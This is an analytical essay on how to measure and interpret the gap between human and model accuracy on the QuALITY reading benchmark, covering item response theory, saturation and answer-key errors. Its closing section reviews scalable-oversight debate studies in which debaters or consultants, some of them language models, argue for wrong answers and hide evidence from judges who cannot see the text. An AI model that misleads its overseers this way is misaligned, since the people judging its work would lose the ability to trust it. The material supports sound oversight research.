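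A percentile also requires many more answers from each person. If someone reads one QuALITY passage and answers 18 questions with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of their score is about 7 points, so differences in rank would mostly reflect luck. To reduce the error to 3 points, each person would have to answer 100 questions, which means reading five or six passages over five or six hours.

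### Item response theory

An average gap doesn't show which questions produce it. Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, estimates the skill of each test-taker and the properties of each question from the full table of right and wrong answers. The common two-parameter version gives the probability that a test-taker answers a question correctly as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

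Here *θ* is the test-taker's skill, *b* is the question's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates skilled test-takers from unskilled ones. When skill equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. When skill is one unit higher, it is 73% for a question with *a* = 1 and 95% for one with *a* = 3. If *a* is zero, everyone has a 50% chance. A computer program searches for the values that best fit the observed answers.

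The 50% is too low for a four-option question, because an unskilled test-taker can still guess. A third parameter, *c*, sets a floor, as *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains:

P(correct) = *c* + (1 − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

With *c* = 0.25, someone whose skill equals the difficulty has a 62.5% chance.

In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024) used the two-parameter version to build AdvScore, a measure of how well a question separates people from models. They fit people and models together on one skill scale, then averaged the skill of the above-average test-takers in each group. A question's margin is the probability that a person with the human average answers it correctly, minus the same probability for a model with the model average.

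The made-up questions in the table show how this works. Skilled people have *θ* = 1 and skilled models have *θ* = −1.

| Question | *a* | *b* | People | Models | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard for models only | 2 | 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.76 |
| Hard for everyone | 2 | 4 | 0.2% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Easy for everyone | 2 | −4 | 100% | 99.8% | 0.00 |
| Unrelated to skill | 0.1 | 0 | 52% | 48% | 0.05 |

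A model's failure looks the same on the first two questions. The margin tells them apart, because it also uses the human answers. AdvScore then adjusts the margin for two other qualities:

AdvScore = margin × (1 + *κ*) / (1 + *δ*)

The bonus *κ* rewards discrimination. Sung and colleagues define it through an integral, which works out to *κ* = 1 − e^(−*a*) for a question with positive discrimination. The discount *δ*, which they intend to penalise ambiguous questions, is the spread of the predicted probabilities among the most skilled people. It does this poorly for questions like the last one in the table, where skill makes no difference, because the formula predicts nearly the same probability for every expert and the spread is close to zero. The small margin keeps such a question from scoring well.

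Sung and colleagues applied the measure to four question sets, using answers from people and ten models. Three sets contain general-knowledge questions, and the fourth, FM2, contains claims to check. They built AdvQA, one of the general-knowledge sets, with trivia writers who could see how several models responded to their drafts.

| Dataset | AdvScore | Margin | *δ* | *κ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
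| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.11 | 0.93 |

Bamboogle separates strong test-takers from weak ones as well as AdvQA does, but by 2024 the strong ones were mostly models. TrickMe had the highest AdvScore in 2020, then fell sharply as newer models joined the comparison. FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 on, and AdvQA's score fell least. None of these four datasets is a reading test with a passage, and a builder who applied AdvScore to four-option questions would need to add a floor for guessing.

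AdvScore has a more basic limit because it puts people and models on a single scale. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) notes that the two-parameter version always predicts that the test-taker with more skill does better, whatever the question. If models are more skilled overall, every question with positive discrimination gets a negative margin. Suppose that such a test contains the kind of question its builder is looking for, one that every person solves and every model fails. The formula can't represent this pattern and will treat the question as one on which skill hardly matters.

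Sung and colleagues found questions with negative AdvScores that people answered correctly more often than models did. They took this to mean that raw success rates mislead, but the single scale could also produce this result. The LSIRM method relaxes the fixed order by adding a term for how well a given model suits a given question. A simpler remedy is to estimate each question's difficulty separately for people and for models and look for large differences. School test makers use a similar comparison to find questions that are unfair to one group of pupils. Estimating difficulty separately requires many more human answers per question than the three that QuALITY collected for its human score.

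Another extension helps separate hard questions from faulty ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) adds a ceiling, the highest probability that even a very strong model will match the answer key. Stronger models match the key more often when a question is hard but its key is correct, and less often when the key is wrong. Land and Bikel ranked questions from seven benchmarks by how well the second pattern fitted the answers of 114 models. GPT-5.4 classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions as having wrong keys, based on assessments from several strong models.

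Those checks came from models, and a sound question would produce the same pattern if stronger models chose one of its distractors more often than weaker ones did. Land and Bikel acknowledge that a low ceiling can also mean a question is too hard for the best models. A builder can use the method to decide which questions to send back to careful readers, but only those readers can tell whether the key or the models are wrong.

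### What a report of a gap should state

- Human and model accuracy, the number of questions and passages behind each, and whether both sides answered the same questions.
- The standard errors of both scores and of the gap, with an allowance for questions that share a passage.
- The chance level, and how blanks count.
- The average score of single readers as well as any panel score, and the number of model runs and the way the builder combined them.
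- Who the readers were, how the builder chose and paid them, what time and tools they had, and whether they had helped to set the key or filter the questions.
- What the model saw, including any excerpts, examples or tools.
- Which questions the builder removed for low agreement, and both scores with and without them where a key exists.
- Whether the scored model, or a close relative, helped to write or filter the questions or to check their keys.

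## What happens to the gap as models improve

Pang and colleagues measured a gap of 38 points between people and models on QuALITY in December 2021. Within eighteen months, it had fallen to about 11 points. The table tracks the top score on their leaderboard. People scored 93.5% on the whole test and 89.1% on the HARD subset.

| Date | System | All questions, % | HARD, % | Gap, all | Gap, HARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
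| December 2021 | DeBERTaV3-large with excerpts | 55.4 | 46.1 | 38.1 | 43.0 |
| May 2022 | The same model with a new training method | 62.3 | 54.7 | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| June 2023 | GPT-4 with RAPTOR retrieval | 82.6 | 76.2 | 10.9 | 12.9 |
| September 2024 | GPT-4o with RAPTOR retrieval | 83.1 | 77.3 | 10.4 | 11.8 |

The first gain, seven points, came from better training of the 2021 model, and the second, twenty points, came with a much larger model. After that the record hardly moved. The half point gained between June 2023 and September 2024 is about 11 of the 2,128 test questions.

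Models were still improving, but few developers were submitting them to the leaderboard. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024) gives Claude 3 Opus 90.5% on QuALITY with one worked example in the prompt and 89.2% with none. Claude 3 Sonnet and the older Claude 2.1 scored 85.9% and 85.5% with one example. All three models scored higher than the entry that took first place on the leaderboard six months later.

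The 90.5% is hard to place in the table because Anthropic doesn't specify which questions it used. It compares the result with the 55.4% and 93.5% for the whole test, but a caption describes the questions as ones that hurried readers can't answer, which fits the HARD subset. People were still 3.0 points ahead if Anthropic used all the questions, but the model was 1.4 points ahead if it used only the HARD ones.

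Either difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the human score. That score came from a panel of three, and a single reader would probably score lower, so the gap between one careful reader and the best model may have closed by March 2024.

As of November 2025, the QuALITY leaderboard had no entry later than September 2024, and there is no comparable published score for a model from 2025 or 2026. Atmakuru and Goyal used QuALITY in 2026, but without showing the models the passages. Today's best models would very probably beat 90.5%, given how much they have improved on other tests, but the current gap between humans and models on QuALITY is unknown.

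### What forecasters expected

In February 2022, elifland posted a question, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score* (2022), on the public forecasting site Metaculus. It was about how well models would do on QuALITY's HARD questions by January 1, 2025. The SAT-style score corrects for guessing. When the question opened, the best model had scored 28.1 and people had scored 85.4.

The question resolved at 69.7 (about 77% in plain accuracy), the corrected score of the September 2024 leaderboard entry. The community prediction on the resolved question is 80.6 (about 85%), from 36 forecasters. They could revise their predictions for almost three years, so this figure doesn't show what they expected in 2022.

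The official result fell short of the forecast of 80.6, but Claude 3 Opus had probably beaten that result. If 49% of the questions Anthropic used were HARD, as in the test portion, Opus must have answered at least 81% of the HARD ones correctly to reach 90.5% overall, even if it answered every EASY question correctly. Its corrected score would then be at least 74, or 87 if it did equally well on both kinds. The forecast lies about halfway between the two, so the forecasters may have been nearly right about how well models would do but wrong about which results would count.

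On two companion questions, the community predicts a score of 96.9 for January 2030 (11 forecasters) and 99.1 for January 2040 (22 forecasters). These scores may be too high for any honest reader to reach. A corrected score of 96.9 means matching the answer key on 97.7% of the HARD questions, so a reader could disagree with the key on only about one question in 43.

The debaters who checked answer keys for Michael and colleagues doubted 3% of them and found another 10% completely arguable. If they were right, a reader who always chose the better answer and agreed with the key on half of the arguable questions would score about 92%, or 89 after the correction. A model that scored 97 would match some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it had learned the question writers' habits or had seen the answers.

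### Which tests stay useful longer

Akhtar and colleagues left human scores out of their measure of saturation, which they applied to 60 benchmarks, including QuALITY. It compares the best score on a test, *s*₁, with the fifth best, *s*₅, both as fractions:

R = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*)

saturation index = e^(−R²)

Here *n* is the number of questions. The index is close to 1 when the five scores are nearly equal and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues count values of 0.7 or more as high.

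The index depends on which models someone has tested. The top five scores on QuALITY's leaderboard range from 62.3% to 83.1%, which gives an index of 0.005. Adding Anthropic's four best one-example scores, assuming they are comparable, changes the top-five range to 83.1% to 90.5% and raises the index to 0.33. If five models from 2026 scored between 95% and 97%, the index would be 0.79.

The index also depends heavily on the second square root in its formula, the one over *n*, which makes it treat QuALITY's 2,128 test questions as if there were 46. Akhtar and colleagues chose this so that a few enormous benchmarks wouldn't dominate their results. With the ordinary standard error, the hypothetical scores of 95% and 97% would be more than three standard errors apart, and the index would be almost zero. Allowing for questions that share a passage would reduce the difference to about two standard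 errors, but even that wouldn't mean the test had stopped working.

When Akhtar and colleagues tried using the full number of questions, the benchmarks' ranking changed little (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. Their count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks out of 60 is therefore much less reliable than their comparisons between kinds of benchmark.

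In those comparisons, age and the number of questions were most consistently related to saturation. Among benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, though this trend could be due to chance. Tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because a larger *n* lowers the index even if the scores stay the same. But more questions also let a test detect smaller differences, so the advice to write more is sound.

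Hidden test sets did not last noticeably longer than public ones. Akhtar and colleagues reasonably conclude that builders shouldn't rely on secrecy alone, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to show that hiding the answers has no effect. If hidden tests really saturated half as often as public ones, 25% of the time instead of 50%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance that two or more of the four were saturated. Hiding the answers also helps keep high scores believable.

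It is also unclear whether human-written tests last longer. Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. The paper's abstract includes this as a finding, but the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and according to the paper's discussion, age could explain some of the difference. Fully machine-written benchmarks had low saturation too, but they were recent. Age also explained most of the apparent advantage of multilingual tests, which were on average 16 months younger than English-only ones.

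Regular updates don't guarantee that a test will stay useful for long either. LiveBench, which adds new questions that models are unlikely to have seen in training, had an index of 0.99, although its best models scored only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, meaning that the top models have similar scores well below 100%. Later models may spread out again on the same questions, since there is more room for scores to differ than on a test where the top five are all around 97%.

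Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, offer a theoretical account of how a fixed test wears out. They write the power of one question to tell models apart as

φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*)

where θ is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best current models, and *z*, between 0 and 1, is how far the question has leaked into training data or become predictable in other ways. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability are equal. A question far below the models' level tells a builder nothing because every model answers it, and one far above it tells nothing because every model fails. As *c* rises, fewer and fewer of a fixed set of questions do any work.

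Esposito and Zhang argue from this that replacement questions will need increasingly scarce and expensive experts. This assumes that what is hard for models is also hard for people, and they rank questions by how likely a competent human expert is to answer them. A test builder who wants questions that people find easy and models fail is looking for exceptions to that ranking. The reading exams that Li and colleagues studied give a reason to doubt the assumption, but they also contained hardly any such exceptions. If these questions have nearly run out, the cost of writing them doesn't matter much.

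### Tests that are easy for people

Some test builders kept looking for questions that people can answer and models fail, but moved beyond passage reading, as in SimpleBench and Humanity's First Exam. Results on these tests can't substitute for a current QuALITY score.

SimpleBench had almost no gap left even before its builders crossed out the claim that people do better than models. Claude Fable scored 1.8 points below the human baseline, which is probably less than the standard error of either score. With about 200 questions, a model's score has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The average score of nine people would have a standard error of more than 3 points if their scores typically differed from that average by 10 points.

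Humanity's First Exam (Kelly and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) tests how reliably models get easy things right. It groups its prompts into families of four closely related ones. Under the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a family only if it succeeds on every attempt at all four prompts. The top five models were nearly perfect on single attempts but averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models tested, the difference between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 8 to 80 points.

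A model can score lower under the stricter rule without having a new weakness. If it has an independent 97% chance of answering each prompt correctly, it will get four in a row right only 89% of the time, and requiring it to be right on repeated attempts at each prompt would lower that further. A person who answers 91% of questions correctly, with independent mistakes, would get four in a row right 69% of the time, so a comparison with people has to apply the same rule to them.

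The measure is still valuable, because it separates models that score alike on single attempts and because many uses of a model depend on it never failing. The builder of a reading test could write four versions of the question about why Marta gave her brother the key, with different names, wording and order of options, and count the question as solved only if the model picked the right option every time. Scoring claims in pairs, as Karpinska and colleagues did for novels, is a smaller version of the same idea.

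Even for this exam, the builders had to filter against models to find material, keeping an initial prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This filter was lenient because each prompt had 20 chances to produce an error. If every model had a 3% chance of getting a prompt wrong on each try, 46% of prompts would pass by chance. This may be one reason the top models did so well on the finished exam.

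### What a closed gap can mean

A model from 2026 might match the human score on QuALITY because it reads long stories as well as people do, or because it memorized the stories during training. Errors in the answer key might also limit both scores, which would hide any remaining difference between the model and people.

Even when a model can recite a story, a test builder can check whether it is answering from memory by changing the passage. Suppose the boat story said that Marta's brother got up before dawn on Saturday and painted the last side, and that he had nothing to hide as he rowed out. The answer to the question about the key would change from B, that he hadn't earned the boat, to A, that he had finished the job. Someone who reads the new version will pick A, while a model that relies on its memory of the original will still pick B.

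New stories are a broader check, but they may be easier or harder than the old ones, so people need to answer both sets. If people score 93% on both the old and new questions while the model falls from 95% to 88%, memory or some other familiarity with the old test probably added about 7 points to its old score. If people also fall by 7 points, the new questions are harder. Using new writers would help separate memory of the stories from familiarity with the old writers' habits.

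Wrong answer keys can account for most of the questions a strong model is marked wrong on. Suppose a model scores 95% on QuALITY's 2,128 test questions, 3% of the keys are wrong, and the model never agrees with a wrong key. It is marked wrong on 106 questions, about 64 of them because the key is wrong. The other 42 or so are real reading errors, about 2% of the questions with correct keys. To raise its score from 95% to 96%, the model would have to halve its real errors, and a model that answered every question correctly would score 97%.

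To check whether the model's remaining misses come from wrong answer keys, the test builder could give the missed questions to new readers who haven't seen the key or the model's answers. These readers should also get a random sample of the questions where the model matched the key, because some of those keys may be wrong too. If the readers mostly agree with the model on the missed questions, the test has reached its ceiling. If they mostly agree with the key, the model is still making real mistakes.

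A model that had become a better reader would have to pass all of these checks. Its answers would change correctly when the passage changed, its score would hold on new stories when people's scores did, and few of its errors would remain after the answer key was rechecked. Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturation is good news when it reflects mastery of the task. Nobody has published the checks that would show such mastery in a current model on QuALITY.

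### Judges who can't read the passage

Researchers also use QuALITY to study how a person might supervise an AI system that knows more than the person does, which doesn't require models to fail the test. It suits this purpose because people can answer nearly all the questions after reading the whole passage but often can't otherwise. In debate experiments, debaters who can see the full passage try to persuade a judge who can't, and the answer key shows whether their arguments led the judge to the right answer.

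*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested debate with human debaters. People who knew the passage wrote one argument for the right option and one for a wrong option. Judges who hadn't read the full passage then chose between the two options. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, but extracts the writers had selected from the passage did. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about as well without the arguments as with them.

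Michael and colleagues got a better result in 2023 with longer debates between two people, in which the judge saw only the arguments and the short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Other judges heard from a single consultant, who argued for the right option half the time and for a wrong one the other half. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultations, and the debates were about a third shorter than the consultations.

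The judges' errors also had different causes in debates and consultations. In debates, 46% came from mistakes by the debater defending the right answer, while in consultations, 52% came from the consultant hiding the relevant evidence. With more skill, debaters might avoid those mistakes, but consultants might get even better at hiding evidence. This is the main argument for expecting debate to keep working as AI systems become more capable, although it rests on an analysis of errors by human debaters.

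If the debaters' doubts about the answer keys were justified, even a perfect judge would have scored about 92%, which puts the 84% about 8 points below the practical maximum rather than 16.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges were 88% accurate after reading the debates, compared with 60% when they had only the question and two options. Language models acting as judges were 76% accurate, compared with 48%. After correcting for guessing, which would give 50%, human judges improved from 20% to 76% and model judges from about zero to 52%. When Khan and colleagues made the debaters more persuasive, without using the answer key, the judges became more accurate, so on these questions persuasiveness helped the honest debater more than the one defending the wrong answer.

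These studies differ in the length of the debates, the debaters and the selection of questions, so they don't show why the early experiments failed and the later ones succeeded. Quotations may partly explain the difference. In the first study by Parrish and colleagues, it was the extracts that helped judges, and in the later experiments debaters could back their claims with quotations that the judge knew were real. A debater who misrepresents Marta's motives can't easily explain away a real quotation about bare wood.

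If so, debate may help mainly by showing the judge the relevant parts of a hidden text. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) reports results consistent with this, using weaker models to judge stronger ones on several kinds of task. Debate beat having the judge answer alone on reading questions where only the debaters had the text. Results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters but less ability. A good result on QuALITY therefore doesn't establish that debate would help a person judge an argument too difficult for them to follow.

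In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained models to win debates about long reading passages by having them debate copies of themselves. Model judges became more accurate when they judged the trained debaters, but not when they judged a lone consultant trained to persuade.

Stronger models make debate experiments on QuALITY easier in one way, because a debater has to understand the passage to argue about it well. But a model used as a judge may now remember the story it isn't supposed to have read, and the best models already score far above chance without seeing the passage. Each experiment therefore needs to test its judges without the debate, on the same questions and pairs of options. Human judges are safer, since few will have read the obscure science fiction that makes up most of the test.
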